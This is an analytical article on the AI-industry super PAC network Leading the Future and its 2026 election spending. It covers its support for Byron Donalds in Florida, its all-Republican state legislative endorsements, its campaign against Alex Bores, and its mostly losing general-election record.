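Supporting Donalds may also have helped Leading the Future with the White House. Trump's aides had at first disliked the group, partly because former staff of the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer ran it. By February 2026 tensions had eased and the group was trying to work with Trump's outside political advisers, a source told NBC News, according to a copy of its report on NBC News Clone. Advertisements promoting Trump's endorsement of Donalds fitted that effort, though nobody involved gave that effort as a reason.

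### From the launch to Florida

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused their opponents of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. They planned to support both state and national candidates, starting in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

Six months later it chose Florida, which was not on that list. NBC News reported that this was the group's first state-level race and that Donalds was the first candidate for governor it had supported. A source familiar with the decision said the industry was preparing for a larger presence in the state.

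Moffatt also told NBC News that some of the $5 million would pay for a "long-term, educational effort around the benefits of AI", so the pledge was never only for electing Donalds. The group could have spent part of the remaining $2 million on that effort through another organisation, in which case the money would not appear in American Mission Florida's accounts.

### Endorsements for state legislatures

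On 23 April 2026, Leading the Future announced its first endorsements for state legislatures, according to The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative* (2026). All 18 were Republicans:

| State | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Justin Wilmeth |
| Florida | Daniel Perez, Sam Garrison, Fiona McFarland |
| Georgia | John Albers, Shawn Still |
| Michigan | Matt Hall, Parker Fairbairn, Rylee Linting, Bill G. Schuette |
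| Mississippi | Jill Ford, Bart Williams |
| Pennsylvania | Alec Ryncavage, Tracy Pennycuick, Greg Rothman |
| Texas | Trent Ashby, Brett Ligon |
| Utah | Daniel McCay |

None of the four states the network named at its launch appears here. In Florida and Michigan, the group favored House leaders. Hall was speaker of the Michigan House, and in Florida the group endorsed both Perez, the sitting speaker, and Garrison, who would succeed him. A speaker can stop a bill from reaching a vote, as Perez had just done, so a friendly speaker may be more useful to the industry than several ordinary members.

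The new speaker called on members in November to treat AI as urgent, so backing Garrison has had no obvious benefit yet. Garrison could still favour mild rules.

The announcement does not show how much money, if any, followed the endorsements. The network promised a Democratic list soon afterwards, but in mid-August Chenoweth still counted 18 endorsements, all of Republicans. The two candidates for governor were also Republicans. In federal races, by contrast, the network spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats.

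### Kansas, and what the filings leave open

The Kansas money supported Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor. Chenoweth did not say which committee paid, so there may be a Kansas counterpart to American Mission Florida, but no reporting on the network names a counterpart in any state.

Leading the Future's federal reports show that its balance fell by $19.6 million between April and June and that it took in little new money. That drop is slightly less than the $20 million that Axios reported it sent to American Mission and Think Big. Any state gift from the lead super PAC in those three months must therefore have been small, and could not have included the missing $2 million for American Mission Florida. The Kansas money must have come later or from elsewhere in the network.

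More than $7 million of the super PAC's spending is unexplained and seems to date from after June. It could include the Kansas money and a second payment to Florida. The group's post-election report, due on 3 December, would list any payments from the last weeks of the campaign.

Leading the Future may have planned to enter a series of state races, but the only other sum reported for a state candidate is about a quarter of what went to the Florida race.

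### Florida beside the federal races

The $3 million for Florida equals 8 per cent of the $37.6 million that Citation Needed counts across the network's 50 federal races, which averaged about $750,000 each. This comparison slightly overstates spending in Florida, because the $3 million is what the state committee received, while the federal figure counts money spent on campaigning. The committee reportedly spent $2 million in March, which is about 5 per cent of the federal total.

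| Candidate | Race | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (opposed) | US House, New York | $8.2 million |
| Darline Graham | US Senate, South Carolina | $5.2 million |
| Byron Donalds | Governor of Florida | $3 million received by the state committee |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. | US House, Illinois | $1.4 million |
| Julia Letlow | US Senate, Louisiana | $1.2 million |
| Ty Masterson | Governor of Kansas | $800,000 |

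The size of the Florida sum may partly reflect the cost of advertising in such a large state.

*The AI factions* (Gage 2026) uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer to put the federal total spent by the industry's super PACs at $27.9 million as of 6 November. That is probably too low, since Transformer's writers had already reported $28.4 million by mid-October.

### Attacking Bores, backing Donalds

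The network spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York City, where it tried to defeat Alex Bores, an author of the RAISE Act. It opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the act than the one Hochul signed.

Punishing one legislator could warn others. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes Vlasto as saying, "Bores just happened to be first, but he's not the last." A lawmaker in Florida or Ohio thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could see that it might draw similar attacks. The network could therefore affect state law through a federal race, without giving to a state committee.

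The attack also drew in the opposing network, Public First, which spent about $15 million supporting Bores, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept, put the two networks' combined spending on the race lower, at $21.3 million. The race became the most prominent election fight over AI in the country.

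The network had chosen to make an example of Bores, and he lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. But Lasher had similar views. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Encode opposes Leading the Future, and candidates who start out little known often rise in the polls. Public First's $15 million could also explain much of Bores's rise.

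In Florida, the network did not attack anyone. It supported Donalds, the front-runner, with advertisements about Trump, which gave its opponents little to react to. This was cheaper and less likely to cause a backlash, but it sent no warning to legislators and did not commit Donalds to anything.

Bores lost and Donalds won, as the network wanted, but neither winner had publicly adopted its position on state AI laws. Lasher, who beat Bores, had sponsored such a law. Donalds was still saying in June that states needed to lead, although Insurance Journal reported that he had privately endorsed a light federal standard.

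### Other ways into state politics

The network's dark-money group, Build American AI, can work on state policy without supporting any candidate. It runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter AI rules. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it opposes state-level regulation and has urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework. This may be the network's most direct involvement in debates over state law, but there is no published total of the group's spending in each state.

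Building the Future, the super PAC for supporters of data centres, is known to have spent money only on federal races, although data centres mattered more to state and local governments than to Congress. Citation Needed puts that spending at $2.5 million, some of it for Graham in South Carolina. On election day voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and no reporting links the committee to any of those campaigns.

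Meta, the owner of Facebook, focused much more on the states than Leading the Future did. It set up one group for California and another for state candidates across the country (Brennan Center, 2025), and Chenoweth put its commitment at $65 million. In Texas, a committee backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million on state races by the spring, while Leading the Future's money there went to candidates for Congress (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

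### How the network's position changed by November

"Our recent success across other primaries has allowed us to expand our footprint," Moffatt told Fox News in April. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries, according to the article that Lieu's office posted.

That count is weak evidence of the money's effect, because many of the winners were already strong candidates. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future, for example, spent $1.1 million on two Georgia Republicans in primaries for safely Republican seats, as Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reported.

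#### The October retreat

By October the network was avoiding close races. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs on both sides had gone to contested general-election races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and Graham's was the only competitive race it had spent money on. Its total rose to about $10 million in the final week.

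Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A poll of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio somewhat supports this view. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. But Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future, commissioned the poll, and people do not always vote the way they tell pollsters they will.

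The retreat may have had other causes. A group that wants allies in Congress has reason to give to members in safe seats, who are likely to stay for years. Many of the close races also involved Republicans in a bad year for their party, so the network may have been avoiding likely losers.

Leading the Future's choices had become hard to explain by policy alone. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Hashim and Irwin also reported that the super PAC had received no donations between July and September, and that an aide to Ron Conway, an early backer, said Conway regretted giving. They concluded that the super PAC's positions on pre-emption had become untenable because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation.

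#### The general election

The network's largest general-election commitment was to Graham, who lost the South Carolina Senate race in November to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, described it as the only competitive race the network had entered. Gage counted two more losses, by Republicans running for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and wrote that the network had lost every competitive race.

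Both assessments cover races for Congress and leave out Donalds, who won by 1.3 points. Judged by that margin, the network had at least one competitive win. But its known spending in Florida came months earlier, when Donalds looked safe, so his win is poor evidence that the network could choose or influence a close race.

The losses are also weak evidence that voters rejected AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans backed by Public First lost too. If voters had been punishing only the industry's candidates, Public First's Republicans should have done better. In one Florida House district, Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

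Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests and ballot measures, but that the Democratic victory would still change AI policy. Hashim expected members of Congress to have less reason to fear the industry's money and to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with narrower pre-emption, though Trump would still have to sign it.

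If Hashim is right, states will keep more of their power over AI than Leading the Future wanted. Governors such as Donalds would then matter more to the industry, and the network would have more reason to spend on state races than it had in 2026.

After the election, the network said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". It still had just over $20 million, enough for six more payments the size of the one it made in Florida.
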